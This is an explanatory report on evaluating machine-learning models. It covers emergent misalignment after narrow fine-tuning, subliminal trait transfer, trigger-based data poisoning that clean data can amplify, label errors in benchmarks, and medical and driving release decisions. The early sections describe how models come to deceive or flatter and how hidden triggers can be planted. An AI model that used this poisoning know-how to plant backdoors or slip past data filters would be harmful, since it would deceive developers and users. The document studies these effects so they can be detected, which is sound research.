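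In one case, the damage was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model trained on insecure code again, this time on secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1% after 35 steps, or 120 examples by their count. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code. Later work by Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment can return when a prompt resembles the original training data, so a low score after such a repair does not prove that the problem is gone.

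### What a single misalignment score misses

The thresholds of 25% and 75% depend on how researchers measure misalignment. In most studies, they ask a model a few dozen questions at most, have another model judge the answers, and report the share judged misaligned. Domingues and colleagues argue that this method can hide which behaviours changed and can count a loss of ability as misalignment.

Their alternative uses 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. It leaves out items on the subject of the fine-tuning, and it measures each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

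shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 60% of cases before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards, the shift is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets. The score from Betley and colleagues' eight main questions correlated strongly with the average shift across behaviours (0.84), but it was a poor predictor of which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on the eight questions, although their shift in discrimination was 0.18.

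A score of 0% in the mixture experiment therefore doesn't show that the model was unchanged. Wang and colleagues used 44 questions rather than eight, but Domingues and colleagues found much the same weakness when they tested an extended set of 56.

The models also differed greatly in susceptibility, with average shifts from 0.001 to 0.565. The most affected model lost nearly seven percentage points on ability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may be lost competence. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, which makes small differences between models unreliable.

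### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers cannot always prevent these problems by removing bad examples before training, because sometimes nothing in an example shows that it is bad. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, which they call subliminal learning. For instance, when a teacher model that prefers owls writes lists containing only numbers, a student model fine-tuned on those lists comes to prefer owls too.

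This works only if the teacher and student start from the same model. The numbers probably carry small statistical traces of the teacher's parameters, and training on them moves the student's parameters toward the teacher's. A filter for harmful content would not remove any of the examples.

Examining the trained model may work better than examining the data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* studies a student model that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. The paper compares the student's internal activity on unrelated web text with the original model's, and the difference translates into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

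### When clean data strengthen the poison

Adding clean data to dilute what a filter missed can instead strengthen its effect. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases of this in *Homeopathic Learning*. They instructed a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. A student trained on these lists plus 100,000 others, written for other users without the German instruction, answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never when it didn't.

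Longer training doesn't explain the result, because the same number of steps on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German. The effect also occurred in settings without a teacher model:

| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned data only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers like a 19th-century writer, after training on archaic bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned answers, after training on examples of cheating | 6.7% | 15.7% |
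| Classifies other digits as 7, after training on mislabelled digits | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. Every poisoned example combines a task (continuing a list of numbers) with a trigger (the name Michael), so the data don't determine which of them goes with German. Suppose the task is a feature of size 10 and the trigger a feature of size 1, and their weighted sum must equal 1 for the model to answer in German. Regularisation favours small weights, and the smallest that meet this condition are 10/101 for the task and 1/101 for the trigger. The task then contributes 99% of the sum and the trigger 1%. An ordinary chat prompt that mentions Michael contains only the trigger, so the model answers in English.

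The clean examples contain the task without the trait, which forces the weight on the task towards zero. The trigger then has to account for the trait on its own, and its weight rises to 1. The general formula for the share of the trait that appears when the prompt contains only the trigger is

share = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)]

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. a and c measure how strongly regularisation limits the task and trigger weights, respectively. With 5,000 poisoned examples and Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the share is 3% without clean data. It rises to 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples, but stays at 3% if the clean data are unrelated (q = 0).

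The formula captures the main pattern, but its constants are only illustrative, so its closeness to the measured 72% is not evidence for it. It also does not explain why one of the models learned the trait from 50,000 or more poisoned examples without any clean data.

In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, by contrast, clean data did weaken the effect, probably because there was no trigger. Their correct and incorrect examples answered the same kinds of question, and nothing in the prompt distinguished them. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from their number lists, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

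A trigger can arise by accident. Suppose the three hospitals pool their patient letters, and the letters from one hospital carry its letterhead and routinely play down bad results. Because the other hospitals' letters are accurate, a model trained on the pool can learn to play down bad results only when the letterhead is present. A trial model trained only on the first hospital's letters might look harmless, and so might the final model if testers leave out the letterhead.

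Clarke and colleagues suggest removing such marks before combining data from different sources, though they have not tested this. Their language experiments used small models and poison they had constructed, so no one knows how often the effect occurs by accident. But the hospitals can easily test for it by giving the final model the same test results under each hospital's letterhead and having a specialist compare the letters.

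## Testing a model when the test labels are wrong

Every method described so far needs a test, and the people who labeled the training data often label the test data too. Wrong test labels change a model's score and sometimes make the worse of two models look better.

### What random errors do to a score

Suppose a share n of the test labels is wrong at random, with the errors spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes. A model's answer can match the label because both are right, or because both are wrong in the same way. If the model's true accuracy is a, its measured accuracy is

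a′ = a(1 − n) + (1 − a)n/(K − 1)

If a test has two classes and 5% of its labels are wrong, a model that is right 97% of the time will score 92.3% (0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.05), and a perfect model will score only 95%. Of the first model's apparent mistakes, 63% are mistakes in the labels, so a team that tried to fix them all would waste most of its effort.

With two classes, a tester who knows the noise rate can recover the true accuracy:

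a = (a′ − n)/(1 − 2n)

Here that gives 0.873/0.9 = 97%. If the tester wrongly believed that n was 4%, the answer would be 96%. Random errors also multiply the measured gap between two models by 1 − 2n, which shrinks it, but the better model still scores higher on average.

### Errors that a model can copy

Systematic label errors can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose the doctors misread the blurriest 5% of photographs and label the rest correctly. Model A is right on 97% of both blurry and sharp photographs. Model B is right on 97% of the sharp ones, but it has learned from the doctors' labels and repeats their mistake on every blurry one.

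| | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 97.0% | 92.3% |
| Model B | 92.2% | 97.2% |

A hospital that trusted the test would choose model B.

A small share of wrong labels can hide a serious failure. If 5% of the eyes in a test set are diseased and doctors record a fifth of those, all early cases, as healthy, only 1% of the labels are wrong. A model that makes the same mistakes and no others scores 100%, even though it misses one diseased eye in five. A model that classifies every eye correctly scores 99%, because the early cases it finds count as false alarms.

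### Errors in well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. They used confident learning to flag suspicious labels, then showed flagged examples to five online workers each. On average, about half of the flagged labels were wrong, which put the average error rate across the ten datasets at 3.3% or more. Rates for individual datasets ranged from 0.15% for MNIST to 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches.

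The first estimate for ImageNet was that 6% of images had label problems. Experts then reviewed 1,000 images that the software had not flagged and found problems with 16% of them, which raises the total to about 20%. More than half of those 16% showed both the labelled object and another one, so their labels were incomplete rather than false.

Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it did change their ranking on the images that had a wrong label and a clear correct one. On these images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first place to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks are better at learning the labellers' systematic mistakes.

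The choice of images probably exaggerates the reversal. The images were flagged using predictions from a related network, ResNet-50, and the corrected labels were the ones it had suggested. This gives ResNet-50 and similar networks an advantage on this subset. There is still a risk of rewarding copied mistakes, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Missing objects

Labels can also be missing. In object detection, a model draws a box around every car or person in a picture. If the labellers overlooked a distant car and the model finds it, the correct detection is counted as a false alarm.

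Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, paid for 5,000 hours of work to relabel four such datasets. Three annotators in turn marked every object they could see, and others drew the boxes. At least 11 people voted on each object's class, and their votes gave a soft label. The number of labelled objects rose by 60% in KITTI (street scenes) and by 40% in the relabelled part of COCO (everyday scenes). The other two datasets gained 5% and 9%. Most of the newly labelled objects were small, partly hidden or tightly packed.

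The increase for KITTI overstates its makers' mistakes. Of the 22,710 objects without an original box, about 71% lay in regions that the makers had marked "don't care" and deliberately left unlabelled. Outside those regions, only 545 of the missing objects were at least 40 pixels tall. Similarly, part of COCO's increase arose because its makers sometimes drew one box around a whole crowd.

The table gives each model's average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding more objects with fewer false alarms:

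| | COCO, old labels | COCO, new labels | KITTI, old labels | KITTI, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 52.1 | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| RT-DETR | 52.4 | 47.2 | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8 | 51.7 | 47.8 | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 | 43.1 | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| YOLO-World | 44.5 | 43.8 | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 28.7 | 28.6 | 9.3 | 9.6 |

On COCO, scores fell by up to five points, and only models next to each other in the ranking changed places. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that rankings are largely stable, but KITTI is an exception. The three models that had trained on KITTI's labels lost between 39 and 51 points. Grounding DINO, which accepts any object name and had not trained on those labels, rose from fourth to first. The trained models had probably learned which objects KITTI's labellers leave out.

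Software for finding label errors also did badly. On KITTI, three specialised methods had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 23% to 37%. Listing the detections that had no matching label, most confident first, scored 59%. The specialised methods had done much better in earlier studies, which mostly planted artificial errors. The new study did not run both kinds of test side by side, so other differences may explain some of the gap. It still makes sense for a hospital to try the simple list before buying more elaborate software.

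### Building a test set worth trusting

Northcutt and colleagues recommend spending a limited budget on good test labels, even if the training labels stay worse. For the hospitals, that means setting aside a random sample of photographs at each site before training starts.

Two specialists should then read each photograph without seeing the old label, the model's prediction or each other's answer, because suggestions influence people. When Penquitt and colleagues showed annotators a proposed class for kitchen objects, the share who chose it was about 17 percentage points higher than without the proposal. They found no such effect for street scenes in KITTI, so the risk of bias is greatest where objects are hard to tell apart.

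A third specialist settles the disagreements, but should also check some of the photographs on which the two readers agree. In the earlier example, both readers made the same mistake on about 20 of those photographs. If the third specialist checks a random tenth of the agreements, about two of the shared mistakes will turn up, and multiplying by ten gives an estimate of the total. The estimate is rough, because the sample could easily include none of the shared mistakes, or five.

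*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) turns this idea into a general method. The method predicts the final verdict on every photograph from the two readers' labels and other data, then uses the settled cases to correct the average error in those predictions. It weights each settled case by the inverse of its chance of selection, so the organisers must fix those chances in advance and keep them all above zero. In simulations and a test on Wikipedia comments, the method reduced the error of the final estimates by 10% to 17% compared with using the settled labels alone. It assumes that the third specialist is always right.

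Re-reading only the photographs on which the model and the label disagree saves money, but it always favours the model. It removes apparent mistakes that were really label errors and leaves every case in which the model matches a wrong label. Reviewers also have to re-read a random sample of the photographs on which the model and the label agree.

These corrected labels should be the basis for each site's detection rates and false alarms, and for any check of calibration. For a group of eyes with a true disease risk of 2%, 11.6% of the hospitals' original labels would be "diseased", so a network that correctly predicted 2% would seem to underestimate the risk almost sixfold.

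### How many photographs a rare failure takes

Suppose a model misses a share p of diseased eyes. The chance that it misses none of m such eyes is (1 − p)^m. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/m, so a tester who sees no misses can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below that. The last column assumes that 5% of eyes are diseased:

| Miss rate to rule out | Diseased eyes needed, with no misses | Photographs needed |
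|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 1,200 |
| 1% | 300 | 6,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 60,000 |

To show that the model misses fewer than one diseased eye in a thousand, the hospitals would have to test it on every photograph they own, leaving none for training. Even then, the guarantee would cover only the average miss rate across all sites and forms of the disease. Testing on 1,000 diseased eyes at one site could rule out miss rates above 0.3%, while testing on 30 cases of a rare form could rule out only rates above about 10%.

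The labels would also have to be more accurate than any discussed so far. Among 60,000 photographs, 57,000 show healthy eyes. If experts mistakenly labelled one in a thousand of these healthy eyes "diseased", a perfect model would appear to miss 57 of the 3,057 eyes labelled diseased, or 1.9%. Someone therefore has to re-read the photograph for every apparent miss. This check won't find diseased eyes that both the experts and the model classify as healthy, because they aren't counted as misses.

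Finding cases of eye disease would take less work at specialist clinics, because disease is more common among their patients. But those cases may be more advanced than the ones found in ordinary screening, and so easier to detect.

### Getting more from a few good labels

Noisy labels still carry some information about a model's accuracy. Suppose experts re-read a random 500 of the hospitals' 2,000 labelled photographs, and the model was not trained on any of the 2,000. By the experts' labels, the model is right on 94.0% of the 500. It matches the old labels on 85.0% of the 500 and on 86.0% of the other 1,500, so the 500 may be slightly harder than the rest. A combined estimate adjusts for this:

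accuracy = 94.0% + λ × (86.0% − 85.0%)

The best weight λ depends on how closely the old labels match the experts' labels. For the hospitals' noise rate and a model of this accuracy, it is about 0.26, which gives an estimate of 94.3%. *Prediction-Powered Inference* introduced this kind of estimate with λ fixed at 1. In this example, ignoring the old labels gives a standard error of 1.0 percentage point. Setting λ to 1 would raise it to 1.6, while setting λ to 0.26 lowers it to 0.9.

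*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule for planning such a study. If the non-expert measurements are plentiful and explain a share R² of the variation in the true outcome, the number of expert labels needed falls by about the same share. Here R² is 0.28, but with only 1,500 extra photographs the reduction is 21%, so the 500 expert labels give about as much precision as 630 would alone. The expert labels are still essential. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), treating a model's predictions as true labels gave a confidence interval that did not contain the true value.

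Unlabelled photographs can help if the hospitals have several models to compare. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, estimate how all the models' scores are distributed within each true class. They use this to calculate how likely each unlabelled case is to belong to each class, draw labels with those probabilities, and measure the models against them. With 20 to 100 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones, the estimates had about a fifth of the error they would have had with the labelled cases alone. The method assumes that both sets come from the same population. If every model gives early cases a low score, the method will probably count those cases as healthy, and 20 labelled eyes would include only about one diseased eye to correct the mistake.

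For the patient letters, the cheap labels might come from a language model acting as judge. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to use such a judge to certify that a failure rate is below a limit. Suppose the limit is 10% bad letters. Specialists grade 400 letters, 40 of which are bad, and find that the judge flags 90% of the bad letters and 5% of the good ones. At the limit, the judge would flag

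0.05 + (0.90 − 0.05) × 0.10 = 13.5%

of letters. The judge then grades 10,000 new ones. To keep the risk of certifying an unsafe model at about 5%, the hospitals must allow for chance in both sets, which lowers the passing mark to 11.5%. A model has to have a true failure rate of about 7.7% or less to reach that mark. Almost all of the margin comes from uncertainty about the judge's error rates, so grading a million letters would barely help, whereas more specialist grades would.

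*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a corrected judge improves most on human grading alone when about half of the answers are good. Safety tests usually look for rare failures, where a judge's false alarms can outnumber the real failures, so the hospitals should expect less from this approach.

### Prediction sets and noisy labels

Conformal prediction turns a network's probabilities into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The hospitals would proceed as follows:

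1. Take n labelled photographs that the network did not train on (the calibration set).
2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to its label.
3. Sort the scores and find the one in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new photograph, include every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the set contains only "healthy", the patient is cleared, and if it contains both answers, the photograph goes to a doctor. The guarantee holds however good or bad the network is, but only if the calibration labels are correct and new patients resemble those in the calibration set.

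Random label errors usually make the prediction sets too large, because wrong labels tend to have high scores, which raise the threshold. If the target is 90%, 5% of labels are wrong and all of those score above the threshold, the sets contain the true answer 0.90/0.95 = 94.7% of the time. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, measured about 93% on CIFAR-10 images when they used one person's labels, about 5% of which were wrong. They argue that users can generally feel safe with noisy labels.

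Their experiments include an exception that matters in medicine. Coverage fell below 90% when they relabelled examples of the rarest class as the most common one in both the training and the calibration data. A network that has learned to classify early cases of a disease as healthy gives those wrong labels low scores, so the threshold does not rise to compensate.

The overall coverage rate can also be on target when the prediction sets fail for every diseased eye. If 5% of eyes are diseased, sets that contain the right answer for 94.7% of healthy eyes and for no diseased ones still reach 90%. The remedy is a separate threshold for each class, but Sesia, Wang and Tong (2023), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, prove that label errors can raise or lower a class's coverage.

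With the hospitals' random errors, separate thresholds would be safe but nearly useless, because almost every patient would need a doctor. Only 32% of the eyes labelled "diseased" really are diseased. For 90% of the eyes with that label to have "diseased" in their sets, the threshold must be so loose that at least 85% of healthy eyes have it in theirs too, even if every diseased eye does (0.32 + 0.68 × 0.85 ≈ 0.90).

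Sesia and colleagues correct the thresholds using a known or estimated transition matrix. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) tested a related correction on census data with 20% of labels corrupted. The correction lowered overall coverage from 93.1% to 90.7% and made the sets about 5% smaller. Such corrections work less well when errors depend on the image, a case that *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) excludes.

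Cleaning the calibration labels avoids the need for a noise model. In *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026), reducing the share of wrong labels from 4.6% to below 0.9% made the prediction sets smaller at every calibration size tested. The hospitals need relatively few labels for this. With 100 eyes that experts have confirmed as diseased, the threshold for "diseased" is the 91st smallest score. Those eyes can't also be used for the final test, so the experts would have to confirm a separate group.

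## Deciding whether a model is fit for medicine or driving

A model tested against correct labels may still be unfit for use on patients or on the road. The labels may record something other than what users need to know, and the failures that matter may affect people the test left out. Both problems have affected real datasets and at least one system in everyday use.

### Chest X-rays labelled from reports

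Software labelled the largest public collections of chest X-rays by searching radiologists' written reports for the names of diseases. It sometimes assigns a disease when the radiologist found no sign of it. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a report that ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", for an X-ray that the software labelled "pneumonia". Two radiologists reviewed a sample of labels from two of the collections and disagreed with many of them.

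*Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019) describes a similar check of ChestX-ray14, which has 112,120 images. A radiologist looked at about 50 images per class. Of the images labelled as showing an enlarged heart, 70% did. Of those labelled as showing emphysema, a lung disease, 14% did. That is about seven images, so the true share could be from about 6% to 27%.

Test results can also be misleading when the labels are correct. About 80% of the images of pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) showed a chest drain, the treatment for it. A model that recognised only drains would find about 80% of these cases in a test but miss every patient who still needed treatment.

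Radiologists' labels for an X-ray often differ from their labels for its report, so better software for reading reports would not solve the whole problem. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) had two consultant radiologists label 650 X-rays from Cambridge without seeing the reports, and label the reports without seeing the X-rays. A senior radiologist settled disagreements about the images. Of 794 findings marked present on the images, 59% were negative in the reports. Of 618 marked present in the reports, 40% were negative on the images.

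Neither the reports nor the image readings are completely reliable. The doctor who wrote the report knew the patient's history, which can help to tell an infection from fluid, but may have left out a finding that didn't matter for the patient's care. The people who read the images had only the picture and often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.15 for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and 0.67 for fluid around the lungs. People who read the reports scored between 0.80 and 0.94, but this shows only that they agreed on what the reports meant.

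The choice of labels affected which model looked best. Fytas and colleagues ranked models once with each set of labels. For atelectasis, the two rankings of a group of fine-tuned models that had learned from images and text had a correlation of about 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For fluid around the lungs, the two rankings of all the models had a correlation of about 0.96. A hospital could therefore buy a different model depending on whose labels it used. These studies did not track any model's use in a clinic, so it is plausible but unproven that the choice of labels leads to patients being harmed.

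Having a panel adjudicate the labels helps when the image contains the answer. Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* shows a pneumothorax that a panel found after individual readers had missed it. But a panel that sees only the image lacks the patient's history, so the hospital must first decide whether the model should describe the image or diagnose the patient.

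### Health costs as a label for medical need

A proxy label records something easy to measure instead of what users want to know. The best-known failure of such a label involved a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, the aim was to fill a limited number of places with the patients who had the greatest medical need, but the program predicted future medical costs.

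Suppose two patients are equally ill. One sees doctors easily and will cost $10,000 next year. The other has trouble getting appointments and will cost $6,000. If a program offers extra care to anyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, it will select only the first patient, even if its predictions are perfect.

Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019 that this had happened to Black patients, who had lower costs than equally sick white patients because they had less access to care. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports their main result, that correcting the problem would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% is calculated from whom a better rule would select, and doesn't measure how many patients became sicker because the program passed them over.

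The methods described so far for finding wrong labels would not have found this fault, because the cost records were correct. Testing the model separately on each group would not have found it either. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that the model predicted cost equally well for Black and white patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable measure. A comparison with a different measurement, the patients' actual illnesses, exposed the problem.

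Such a comparison does not need to be large. The study of racial biases in datasets compared three possible labels (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions) and reports that 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, were enough to identify the least biased one. But someone first has to suspect the label and collect an alternative.

This case has the firmest link between fault and failure of those here, because the program was in use and replacing the label changed who would get help. However, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the evidence comes from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and that Obermeyer and colleagues warned it might not apply elsewhere. They later developed a fairer version of the algorithm.

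### Unlabelled vehicles and failures on the road

Driving datasets often lack labels for objects that are plainly there. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) examined driving data released by the company Lyft and found label errors in 32 of 46 validation scenes, including unlabeled vehicles. The paper's software, Fixy, ranks possible errors in the data. About 69% of the ten it ranked highest in each scene were real errors, compared with 39% for the best simpler checks.

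When labellers miss an object, a detector trained on their labels learns to treat that part of the image as background. Suppose they overlook 60% of the pedestrians who are partly hidden behind parked cars. A network that learned these labels perfectly would give each such pedestrian a probability of 40%. If the car reacts only above 50%, it ignores all of them, even those the labellers would have marked. If the labellers had instead overlooked 10% at random, the probability would be 90% and the car would react.

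Some evidence suggests that detectors learn such omissions. The models trained on KITTI's street scenes lost at least 39 points when Penquitt and colleagues tested them against fuller labels. The labels are also hard to repair. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found that up to 66% of the label errors for KITTI's pedestrians went undetected, and that careless correction can add more errors than it removes.

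Official records show recognition failures on real roads but do not trace them to the data. In June 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo notified the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, of a recall because its cars could drive into motorway roadworks at speed. The recall potentially affected 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or it failed to recognise the roadworks.

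Missing labels could cause the second failure, but so could a rare layout of cones, a faulty sensor or a flaw in how the car combines its sensors. The report's description of the defect doesn't mention labels. The driving case is therefore the weakest of the three. Researchers have shown that labels are missing and that this affects test scores, and the regulator has recorded failures on the road, but these documents don't link the missing labels to those failures. To test for a link, an investigator would need the training data, a list of the scenes where the car failed, and a second model trained on corrected labels to see whether the failures disappeared.

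### What the EU requires

Under Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system must be relevant to the system's purpose, representative enough for it and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. This is the July 2026 version, as given on the European Commission's *Article 10* page. The Commission's short summary, which is not binding, omits "to the best extent possible".

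The article requires developers to manage how they label and clean data, and to state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". Under this rule, the care program's developers would have had to defend using cost as a measure of need. Developers must also look for biases that could affect health or safety, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. The data must suit the place and setting where the system will be used, so photographs from two hospitals may not be enough for a third with different cameras.

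The article sets no maximum share of wrong labels, no required number of expert readers and no minimum number of patients from each group, so these are left to judgement. If 10% of a developer's labels were wrong, the developer could argue that cleaner ones were impossible to get, and a regulator could reply that the developer could have afforded two doctors to label the data and a third to settle disagreements.

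These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The law firm Arthur Cox says the 2028 date applies to medical devices that need an outside body's approval. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay.

Even the 2028 date is uncertain for medicine. The amended Act allows the Commission to limit specific duties, including those in Article 10, where medical device law gives equal or better protection. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports a further proposal to move medical devices to another part of Annex I, which would mean Article 10 no longer applied to them directly. The proposal was still under discussion at the end of September 2026, when an association of German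 testing companies warned against it in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). Cars are already in that part of the annex, and EU vehicle law is due to adopt matching requirements later.

The date the duties begin also matters for the eye hospitals. A system already on the market before then is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Whether retraining on new labels is a significant design change will often be a matter of judgement.

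### US guidance and technical standards

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before sale and publishes non-binding guidance on the evidence it expects. In its draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which covers devices from design to use, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they established the reference standard (the labels treated as true in testing) and how much the clinicians behind it disagreed. Manufacturers choose the reference standard and have to defend their choice. The final version is on the second of the FDA's two lists of planned guidance.

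Under the FDA's final guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes together with the device. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the plan describes the changes and how the manufacturer will assess them. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that once the FDA has authorised the plan, the changes it covers need no new application.

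For the eye model, such a plan might allow retraining on photographs from a new camera if detection on a fixed, expert-checked test set does not fall at any hospital. The plan should also limit how many retrained versions the hospitals may try on that test set, or require a new test set for the final version.

Two international standards cover part of the method. ISO/IEC 5259, a series on data quality for machine learning that began to appear in 2024, defines measures such as accuracy, completeness and representativeness, and explains how organisations should manage them. Each organisation chooses which measures matter and what level is good enough. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, is a specification for AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive requirements for their data from the vehicle's safety requirements, check the data against them, and assemble the evidence into an argument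 that the remaining risk is acceptable. The specification doesn't set numbers for these requirements, so the developer of a pedestrian detector might have to decide how many partly hidden pedestrians the data must contain and how often labellers may miss one.

### A release decision for the eye model

The laws and standards thus leave the hospitals to set their own pass mark, which they should do before seeing any results. They should start by checking whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' health outcomes or needs, a question from *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*. A label that records whether experts see disease in the photograph would pass, but one that records whether the patient later had treatment would not, because patients who couldn't get an appointment would count as healthy.

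Suppose the hospitals consider two uses. In full release, the model clears patients without a doctor seeing the photograph. In limited use, doctors still read every photograph and the model only decides which ones they read first. The evidence might point to these decisions:

| | Full release | Limited use | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test labels | Two experts read each photograph independently and a third settles disputes | Experts still dispute many early cases | Unchecked labels from the doctors who labelled the training data |
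| Unlabelled photographs | Detection at least as good as the label-only model at every site | Too few diseased eyes to tell | Detection clearly falls at a site |
| Sites | Each site passes on its own patients | A site has too few cases or a new camera | Nobody tested on the site's own patients |
| Detection | At least 90%, with 95% confidence | Below that, but useful for ordering the work | No better than the current order |

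A refusal in the second row applies to the model trained with pseudo-labels. The hospitals could still test the label-only model.

Now suppose the first three rows hold up well and the experts report these invented results:

| Hospital | Diseased eyes tested | Detected | Detection could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 97 | 92% |
| B | 100 | 96 | 91% |
| C | 40 | 31 | 64% |

Hospitals A and B pass. Hospital C does not, even though the model detected 224 of the 240 affected eyes across the three hospitals, or 93%. If most of C's nine misses came from one new camera, C could use the model to decide which photographs its doctors read first while it collects labels from that camera. The doctors should record their own verdict before they see the model's. The reading order also gives them a hint, so the hospital should mix some unflagged photographs among the flagged ones.

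This evidence is hard to gather. If 5% of eyes are diseased, finding 240 diseased eyes takes about 4,800 randomly chosen photographs, more than twice the number of labels the hospitals began with. None of these photographs can have been used in training, even without labels.

The 90% mark may be too strict. The individual specialists in Krause and colleagues' study caught 74% to 82% of the eyes with moderate or worse disease. If doctors in ordinary screening do no better, refusing a model that detects 88% would leave more disease undetected. But a model repeats its mistakes every time a patient comes back, while a second doctor may catch what the first one missed. The hospitals can settle part of this by having their own doctors read the test photographs under normal working conditions. If the model clearly beats the doctors at a site and its misses are not concentrated in one group, a lower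 pass mark is reasonable.

Whether a model can be released also depends on its false alarm rate. If 5% of healthy eyes trigger an alarm, screening 10,000 patients produces 475 unnecessary referrals. A hospital whose specialists can see only 600 patients in the time it takes to screen those 10,000 could not see both these and the roughly 475 patients who really have the disease. Longer waiting times could then undo some of the benefit of finding disease early.

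### When only referred patients get a diagnosis

After release, the hospitals learn the true diagnosis of the patients they refer, but not of those the model clears. These selective outcomes can hide a serious decline. Suppose the hospitals screen 10,000 patients every three months, and compare two ways in which things might change:

| | At release | Model gets worse | Disease becomes rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
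| Patients with disease | 500 | 500 | 421 |
| Share detected | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| Referred patients | 950 | 875 | 879 |
| Confirmed diseased | 475 | 400 | 400 |
| Missed | 25 | 100 | 21 |

The last two columns look almost the same to anyone who sees only the referred patients, but the model misses about five times as many people in one as in the other. The drop in referrals is a useful early warning because it is visible immediately, but it can't show which explanation is right.

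To find out, experts have to check a random sample of the cleared patients. If they re-read 1,500 of the cleared photographs, they should find about four missed cases when the model detects 95% of disease, and about 16 when it detects 80%. Finding 16 would suggest about 97 missed cases among all 9,125 cleared patients (16 × 9,125/1,500), and a detection rate of 400/497, or 80%.

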